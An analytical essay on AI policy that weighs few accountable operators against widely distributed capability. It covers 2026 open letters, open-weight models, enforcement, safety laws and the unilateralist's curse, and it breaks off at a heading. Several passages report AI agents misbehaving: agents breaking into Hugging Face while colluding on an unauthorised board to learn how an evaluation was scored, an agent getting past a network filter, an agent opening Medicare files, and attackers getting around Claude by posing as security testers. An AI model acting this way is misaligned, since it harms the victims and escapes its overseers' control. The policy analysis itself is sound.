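# Few accountable AI operators or widely distributed capability: the conflict between governability and pluralism

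## Two aims for AI policy and why they conflict

Two aims of AI policy, governability and pluralism, are hard to pursue together. Governability is the degree to which a public authority can find, instruct, check, sanction and stop those who run AI systems. Pluralism is the distribution of AI capability among many independent holders, so that none can dominate the rest. An authority can supervise a few known companies far more easily than thousands of unknown ones, but if those few have the most capable systems, they may become too strong for anyone to supervise. Two open letters, published four days apart in July 2026, put both concerns to the US government.

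### The letters of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, including the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. They asked policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on models that anyone may download. They were responding to Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model that came close to the leading American systems at a fraction of their cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration had considered action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

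Reported numbers of signatories differ because the list stayed open. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 28 July, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) put the total at more than 50 companies. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 for 3 August. That longer list includes Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

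*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) is an open letter signed by individual employees of frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day. The signatories warned that these companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier". They were asking for the ability to slow development, not yet for a slowdown, a distinction that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought essential to the letter's support.

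A copy of the signatory list for the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 1,134 names on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison counted 1,324 names on 2 August. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Senior staff signed at higher rates, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

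Support for the two letters overlaps. OpenAI, as a company, signed the letter supporting downloadable models and publicly endorsed its employees' request for a brake. The employees also disagree among themselves, as The Decoder noticed in their published comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants developers to coordinate a slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball does not know whether one will ever be necessary, and Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed while hoping for a future with many superintelligent systems.

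A government could in principle grant both requests by leaving today's downloadable models alone while preparing to slow the development of their successors. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* makes a similar point by placing the letters at different levels of the industry. The requests conflict once the most capable models are downloadable. A government can slow the developers it can reach, but anyone with enough computing power can continue development from a downloadable model. Kimi K3 had just shown how close to the frontier such a model could come.

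### Weights, operators and compute

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which training sets. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A model's operator is the organisation that runs it and can monitor, change or switch off its use. A hosted model stays on servers that its operator controls, and users can reach it only through those servers, as with ChatGPT or Claude.

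In the summer of 2026, export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks after the company's dispute with the White House over a security vulnerability, as Axios recounts in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The government could enforce the controls through one company. It could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way. Nvidia and its co-signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The episode also supports the worry about relying on a few operators, since a single decision in Washington took a widely used product away from its customers.

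Open source requires more than open weights. Truthout explains that under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must also provide the complete code for training and running the system, detailed information about the training data, and the legal freedom to use and share the result for any purpose. Most open-weight releases lack some of this. Their users can adapt the finished model, but they don't get a full account of how its developer made it.

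Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers. Because running a large model takes compute, someone who downloads its weights cannot do much with them without suitable hardware.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities. It requires no access to the original's weights, so a hosted model can lose part of its lead through ordinary conversations with customers. Nvidia and its co-signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful uses.

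### The arguments as premises

The case for governability can take this form:

1. Some harms from AI could be so severe that society needs enforceable rules to prevent them, since punishment afterwards would come too late.
2. An authority can enforce a rule only against an operator whom it can identify and reach.
3. Every additional operator makes this harder, and publishing weights creates operators whom nobody can list.
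4. Therefore only a few accountable operators should run the most capable systems.

The argument depends on the third premise more than its place in the list suggests. Aviation authorities supervise a great many airlines and aircraft, so a need for identifiable operators does not by itself justify having few of them. Someone who wants few must also argue either that regulators lack the capacity to supervise many, or that a larger group will in practice include people who never register. Publishing model weights makes unregistered operators likely, but a licensing system with forty operators of hosted models would not.

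The case for pluralism starts from a different danger:

1. Whoever alone holds a decisive capability, one that lets its holder prevail over everyone else, can dominate them.
2. Rules do not reliably bind such a holder, which knows more about its systems than the regulator does and may come to outmatch the state that wrote the rules.
3. Therefore many independent holders should have the capability, so that each can resist the others.

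The pluralist's conclusion goes further than the premises. If the danger lies in a sole holder, a few evenly matched rivals might remove it, provided they do not collude. To argue for many holders rather than a few, the pluralist must also claim that a small group will collude, merge or fall under one government. The word "decisive" also needs support, because a model that writes software well gives its owner an advantage that falls far short of domination.

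Both arguments could be sound, which is the difficult case because no single distribution of capability satisfies both conclusions. They directly contradict each other on one factual question, whether a state can hold a few very strong operators to its rules. If it can, the pluralist's second premise is false, but if it cannot, restricting capability to a few operators will not make them governable. The pluralist, in turn, must show that wide access will not help attackers more than defenders, and the answer may differ between biology and computer security.

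### An early statement of the pluralist case

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) set out the pluralist argument three years before the letters. It criticised *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed standards for developing and deploying advanced models, mechanisms to ensure compliance, and possibly licences. Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee it won't be misused. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore deny people the model itself and allow them only a restricted service. Employees of the company that runs the service still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build its successor faster than outsiders can, so the gap between them and outsiders grows. In his view a licensing board makes this worse, because every interested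 party will want to control whoever decides who may build the most powerful technology.

Howard also holds that controls on copying will fail, since weights are easy to copy and thieves are resourceful. This seems to conflict with his claim that restricting models concentrates power, because leaks should soon spread that power again. He answers that leaks favour some people over others. He expects full models to go to those who can spend about $100 million on training (his 2023 figure) or are willing to bribe, blackmail and steal, while the law-abiding public gets the restricted service. He therefore fears that power will be concentrated among the rich and the unscrupulous, with governments among those at a disadvantage.

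Howard would regulate uses. People who do harm with a model would be liable for it, operators would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. This proposal depends on a sharp distinction between use and development, and on his statement that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That distinction blurred in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, an incident that Mowshowitz counts as grounds for stricter requirements on laboratories. Howard could reply that running a model in a test is already a use. But then use begins inside the developer's company, before any customer is involved, and rules for it look much like the rules on development that he rejects. This objection does not defeat his argument about unequal access.

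### Four layers of concentration

Power over AI can concentrate at four layers, though Howard mostly treats it as a single quantity that a few companies have or lack. Development is training the most capable models. Service provision is running models for customers. Control over use is the ability to monitor, alter or stop what people do with a model. Ownership is title to the developers, data centres and chips, and the claim on their profits.

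An open-weight model such as Kimi K3 spreads these layers very unevenly. One company trained it, while everyone who downloads the weights controls how their own copy is used. Any firm with enough hardware can offer it as a service, but very few companies own much of that hardware. Truthout points out that Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. All four have signed the letter in favour of open weights. A country could therefore have thousands of independent users of downloadable models and still depend on four companies to run them at scale.

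Ownership can also become less concentrated while control does not. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would spread ownership among many investors but leave control over Claude where it is. Anyone who proposes to "decentralise AI" therefore has to specify which layer they mean, such as development, ownership or control over use. Governability depends most on control over use, because an authority needs someone it can instruct about how AI is used. Pluralists fear domination through development and ownership at least as much, and publishing weights does comparatively little to spread either.

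### Anthropic's position and the interests on each side

On 27 July, between the two letters, Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models*, written by Amodei. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main concern is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or deeply repress its own people. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret. He also worries that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models will not behave as intended. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk because nobody can easily monitor or withdraw them.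 But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

He wants the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against smuggling. He also wants it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he believes can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. Finally, he wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release, which he says will work only if it also happens in China.

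Amodei's position borrows from both arguments. His fear of a dominant state applies the pluralist's first premise to governments, but his remedy is to keep the capability on one side of a border, which may not reassure people outside the United States. The request for testing serves governability and formally treats open and closed models alike, though its effects may differ. None of the three requests includes a rule for models that fail. If failure blocks publication, the most capable open-weight models may become unlawful one at a time, without any ban on the category. If failure has no consequence, the test informs the public but restrains nobody. Amodei wants the results to determine how much extra risk open models carry, and he rejects the other letter's assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

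All the companies in this dispute have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. Limits on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors, whatever else they achieved. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules entrench the largest firms.

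Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more organisations run their own models, and it would lose possible sales under the export controls that Amodei wants. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so cheap models lower its costs and put pressure on the prices its rivals charge. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, so they had little revenue to lose by signing.

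OpenAI's position is less clear. It sells mostly closed models, and The Next Web, in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, counted it among the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Yet it signed the letter within days, which may have been out of conviction or because the letter commits its signatories to nothing. OpenAI would also have strong influence over any system for pacing development, because such a system would have to rely on the leading developers' knowledge of their own models.

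None of this makes either argument false, but it gives extra weight to what the companies concede against their own interest. Nvidia and its co-signatories admit that nobody can recall model weights once they are released. Amodei admits that banning open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition and do nothing about the attackers he worries about.

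## How safety rules are enforced against an AI operator

A hosted model, unlike a published one, has an operator who can receive orders. To enforce a safety rule, a public authority has to detect the forbidden activity, identify who is responsible, order them to comply, verify that they did, sanction them if they did not, and reverse the harm as far as it can. Having few operators makes all of these steps easier, though it helps with some much more than others.

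### From detection to repair

Detection is easiest while a developer is still training a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. AI chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer. Their processing power is easy to measure and report, and a handful of companies dominate key stages of their production. A large training run also needs thousands of chips working together in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity.

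Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one chip almost 800 years. Ten thousand chips would finish it in about a month and draw more than ten megawatts of power.

The hardware does not reveal who is using it, or for what. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department had to issue a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sastry and colleagues also list better algorithms and small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of regulating AI through hardware. After training, a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its models are drafting letters or breaking into a bank, and the best evidence of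 what they are doing is in the operator's own logs.

The company behind a large training run is usually easy to identify because someone signed the contracts for the chips, the building and the electricity. The company also keeps accounts for its customers, but these help an investigator only as far as the customers gave true details.

The order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can instruct a known operator. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was removing access. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company could not verify nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it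 disabled both models for everyone. The small number of operators mattered little here, since a government could send the same letter to forty companies.

The number of operators matters far more for verification, which takes specialists who can test a model and read its operator's records. The main American body doing this is CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and notes that it has no permanent head. That budget comes to $2 million per developer if there are five, but only $200,000 if there are fifty. The scarcity of inspectors is the best practical reason for wanting few operators, although a government could also pay for more inspectors. More money would not settle the doubts about CAISSI's independence.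 Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models.

Sanctions work best on a defendant with something to lose, which every large operator has. Private parties can use this leverage too. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. According to Nagle in *Just the Docs*, the suit rests on a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A suit against five defendants can target most American frontier development only because so few companies do it.

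This concentration of AI capability in a few operators means that punishing one also harms those who depend on it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the June shutdown affected customers who had not known a government decision could shut off a critical supplier. A state that depends on an operator will hesitate to close it down.

Hosted models have their clearest advantage over published ones in reversing harm. An operator can withdraw a model, repair it and restore it, or close one customer's account and leave the others alone. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies back onto Mythos before it lifted the controls altogether. But these measures only stop further harm, and withdrawing a model does not recover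 a file that someone has already used it to steal.

### Operators as gatekeepers

Many safety rules for AI put duties on the operator in order to stop somebody else, the customer who would misuse the model. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed this strategy in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper, in his sense, is a private party who can disrupt another person's wrongdoing by withholding cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts, for instance, defeats any fraud that needs the signature. Kraakman argued that making gatekeepers liable succeeds only under four conditions:

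1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers themselves.
2. The gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to prevent it.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties do not deter some people, such as hackers who work for a foreign state. An AI operator can turn a customer away, but the customer can then try a less careful operator or download a model that nobody monitors. An operator's refusal therefore prevents harm only if no comparable model is available elsewhere. This is a reason to have few operators, but it is an equally good reason to impose the same duties on all operators, provided that no open-weight model can do the same work.

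Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, from chaperones, who watch the people they have let in. The operator of a hosted model can act as both, by checking identities at registration and by monitoring use. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable rely heavily on monitoring. The company says no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards), so it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate and stop the ones that succeed.

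Making an AI operator the gatekeeper assumes that the wrongdoer is someone else. In the most serious incidents of 2026, the AI systems that broke into other people's computers were running in the developer's own tests. An operator in that position is policing itself, so legislators need rules that bind it directly.

### How the law picks its addressees

Legislators in Europe and the United States have deliberately kept the number of regulated developers small by setting a threshold, usually an amount of training compute that only the largest developers reach.

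| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
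| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety protocols, register with a new state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

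A model above the European threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. New York has required developers to register since November 2026, according to WXXI News, so the state will have a list of them before the other duties begin.

California and New York rely largely on documents that AI companies write about themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. These could give the state a second account of the same facts if the auditors see the underlying records and do not depend on the company for their next contract.

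Penalties are far larger in Europe than in California. A company with a turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $600 million in Europe. In California, a $1 million fine will matter little to a company of Anthropic's size, so the embarrassment of a public violation may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Training compute is a convenient trigger for safety rules because a developer can predict it before the run begins. De Mooy calls it a screen and warns against treating it as a definition of risk. A developer can keep its training below the threshold, better algorithms let smaller runs produce the same abilities, and additional training can change what a model does while adding little to total compute.

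Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025. They would regulate companies based on a feature of the business, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger is not specific to any one model, because a developer revises its models constantly, uses unreleased ones internally and holds research secrets that a thief could exploit. A supervisor of the whole company can examine all of this, much as a banking supervisor examines a bank as well as its individual loans. A spending threshold would also exempt a small firm that trains one large model.

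A company-based rule also has gaps. It misses a developer that reaches dangerous capabilities cheaply, and a large firm might avoid it by dividing its work among subsidiaries. The revenue tests in California and New York already combine the two approaches, since they apply only to developers that have crossed a compute threshold. But the incidents of 2026 support Ball and Ramakrishnan on the important point that a rule triggered by a model's release does not cover an agent that escapes from an internal test.

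### The federal vetting framework

No federal statute in the United States sets comparable duties. The administration has an unpublished, voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It began with Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the review procedure, which the order asked several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to design within 60 days. A developer submits a model, and officials use classified tests to measure its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If they designate it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days.

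The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, it could not lawfully have created one on its own, because compulsory permits would need an existing or new statute. Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

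*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a developer that has watched Anthropic lose its products will not treat a request as optional. The think tank is a critic of the administration and infers OpenAI's motives from the sequence of events. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. Bove reports that Anthropic promised federal authorities early access to its future models when Fable and Mythos became available again.

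The Trump administration finished its AI framework around 1 August. The framework does not apply to open models once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials showed the framework to selected technology companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers.

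Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that it also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. The government soon produced 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything of interest was blacked out. On 30 October the government refused to release any part of 30 further records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists these as a seven-page framework dated 31 July, a draft executive order on AI security, and 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch,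 so officials seem to have been approving customers five weeks before they finished the rules.

As of December 2026, the framework is still secret, and Congress has not replaced it. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that she may advance it without her Republican co-author.

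De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but objects that developers cannot tell which models need review, how long a review may last or how to appeal. She wants published criteria, written reasons, and release by default when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own case, supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a fair and transparent process.

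This informal system can work because it covers so few companies. Officials can deal with a handful of them through letters and requests, but fifty would probably need written rules. Having few operators therefore gives the government more control over AI, but it also lets the government govern without published laws that would limit its discretion.

### A case that worked: GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they were security professionals doing defensive tests, and they divided the operation into small tasks that looked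 harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each campaign. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days. It could connect requests from different accounts because they all passed through its servers. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic was applying its own terms of use, so it did not need an order from any authority. It closed the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

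This is the best case for the hosted model as a point of control, because no operator would have noticed the attackers if they had run downloaded weights on their own computers. But although the attackers lost their accounts, nothing in the report suggests that anyone arrested them or recovered what they took, and they could try again with another model.

The whole account is Anthropic's own, including the attribution and the estimate of how much of the operation Claude carried out. The report did not include technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to check it. The company also had an interest in showing that its monitoring works. But it admitted that its product had helped a foreign intelligence operation and that its safeguards had failed at first, which a firm concerned only with its image might not have disclosed.

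### A case that failed: the Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

For those twelve weeks the government could do nothing about an intrusion it did not know had come from OpenAI. Even if Medicare's own systems had recorded unusual access, a network address in a log does not by itself identify an American AI developer. Once Australia had the name, it knew whom to question, and it could have instructed OpenAI just as easily on 19 June if it had known then.

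A delay like this also makes verification harder. Australia needs OpenAI's records to find out what the agent read, whether it copied anything and where the copies went. After twelve weeks, it has few ways to test whether those records are complete. OpenAI can delete any copies that remain on its systems, which no one could promise for an agent running on unknown machines, but it cannot undo a disclosure of medical information.

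Existing laws do not fit the case well. Australia's privacy legislation requires the organisation that holds personal data, not the intruder, to report a breach. The country's main offence of unauthorised access requires intent, which would be hard to show if nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to open the files. SB 53 would probably not have helped even if the victims had been Californian, because most of the incidents it makes reportable involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and reading health records involves none of these.

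The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI discovered the intrusion late, which would be a failure of monitoring, or discovered it early and reported it late, which would be a failure of candour. A regulator would find it hard to tell which had happened without access to the company's records.

### The Hugging Face breach and the training pauses

By then OpenAI already had a much larger incident to explain. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents were probably responsible.

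METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported on it in August. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, another agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they use tools. The Associated Press linked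 this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government sites. Reuters reported at the end of September that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

An advocate of governability can point out that OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems, contained the agents and halted training, and that METR could reconstruct events because one operator held the records. If strangers had been running the same agents on downloaded models, investigators might still be looking for the operators.

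A pluralist can answer that a leading developer had failed to control its own systems, and that an independent company gave the public its first warning. The pauses show that a single operator can stop, but they leave open whether a state could have forced it to. OpenAI decided to pause, defined what the pause covered and kept the decision about when to resume. The federal framework, at least as the executive order describes it, covers models that a developer is about to release, and these agents were in an internal test.

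### Where enforcement depends on the operator's honesty

Even if an operator is willing to lie, a government can see the data centre the operator is building, find out who owns it, and send an order. Anyone with an account can confirm that a public service has gone offline. Once a court has the facts, it can fine a dishonest company as readily as an honest one.

Getting the facts is much harder. The operator's logs may be the only place to see whether customers misused a model, whether a model escaped during a test, which agent carried out an attack, what was in the files it copied, and whether an announced pause in training was real. Detection after training, verification and much of the repair therefore depend on the operator's honesty. Identifying the culprit also depends on it when the culprit is one of the operator's own agents.

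Reporting deadlines still depend on the developer identifying its own incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company that searches less carefully will therefore have fewer incidents to report.

Victims can expose an operator, as Hugging Face's disclosure shows, but only if they notice the attack and someone can trace it. Employees can too, and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers. Auditors could expose problems more regularly. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Having few operators makes it affordable to put competent inspectors in each one. Without inspectors who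 can read the logs themselves, a regulator may learn little more from having fewer companies to oversee.

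## How risk changes with the number of developers and users

An authority can inspect five AI developers more thoroughly than fifty, but that alone does not make five safer. The number of developers may also change how they behave. Each additional developer can release a dangerous model or push its rivals to hurry. The number of users affects risk differently, because an additional user might attack or defend someone but will most often do neither.

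### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, whatever the others think of it. It assumes that every member wants the common good and separately estimates the step's value, with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will probably see that and hold back, but the most optimistic member may still go ahead. The larger the group, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the step's true value.

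Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of wrongly judging that a harmful model is worth releasing, and their errors are independent. The probability that none of them releases it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, this is about 10% for five developers and 64% for fifty.

The chance of a mistaken release depends on how harmful the release would be. In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, developers' errors in estimating a release's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A release with a true value of −1 looks worthwhile to about one developer in six, so with four developers there is roughly an even chance that at least one goes ahead. At −3, the chance is only about 6.5% even with fifty developers. Having many developers is therefore most dangerous when the case against a release is sound but arguable, and the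 harm can occur even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

The same mathematics applies to a step that needs everyone's participation. If a pause in AI development works only when every capable developer joins, one developer that wrongly believes the pause is harmful can make it fail by refusing to join. Each additional developer makes such a refusal more likely.

However, the formula depends on the number of decisions, and one company can make many. A sole developer that makes fifty release decisions, each with an independent 2% chance of error, also has a 64% chance of at least one harmful release. Reducing the number of developers lowers this risk only if the remaining ones make fewer risky decisions in total or err less often.

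Developers who understand the curse can correct for it by recognising that their own decision matters only if all the others have held back, which is evidence that the release is dangerous. Suppose fifteen developers each judge a release correctly 75% of the time, and harmful and beneficial releases are equally likely and equally important. If each acts on its own judgement alone, a harmful model will be released 99% of the time. If each takes the others' restraint into account, there is an equilibrium in which a developer that judges a release beneficial goes ahead only about 15% of the time. A harmful model is then released 43% of the time, although a beneficial one stays unreleased 18% of the time. A binding majority vote would give the wrong answer less than 2% of the time.

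Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone defer to a vote, a law or some other common procedure. The unilateralist's curse is an argument against letting each developer decide alone, and fifty developers who follow a common procedure can be safer than five who don't.

### Shared errors and careless leaders

Real developers are unlikely to err independently. If they hire from the same small pool of researchers and rely on the same tests, they will tend to overlook the same dangers. If all fifty always reach the same judgement, the probability of a wrong release is 2%, the same as with one developer. If they share a judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the probability is about 33%. Shared judgement weakens the case against many developers, but it also makes voting less useful, because a vote cannot correct an error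 that most of the voters make.

Concentrating decisions in one actor removes the unilateralist's curse but exposes everyone to that actor's biases. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest member of a group may decide. A sole developer with a 30% chance of releasing a harmful model is about as dangerous as eighteen developers with a 2% chance each. If that careless developer competes with four careful ones, the combined risk is 35%, so removing the other four lowers it only to 30%.

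A government that wants few developers therefore needs a way to pick careful ones. Commercial success is a poor guide to how careful a developer is, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to one of the world's most successful AI companies.

The historical evidence for the unilateralist's curse is mixed. Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, did great damage by acting alone. Yet Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents may have done more good than harm overall. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that people may remember the successes more readily. They add that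 unilateral action could have been useful in the past, when people were too deferential, and still not be useful everywhere now.

Armstrong (2016) offers a better way to apply the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He points out that society often catches individual mistakes later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious where no such protection exists, which is most likely with rare catastrophes, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups. By this test, mistakenly launching a hosted model is less worrying than mistakenly publishing its weights, because nobody can recall published weights.

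### Racing to be first

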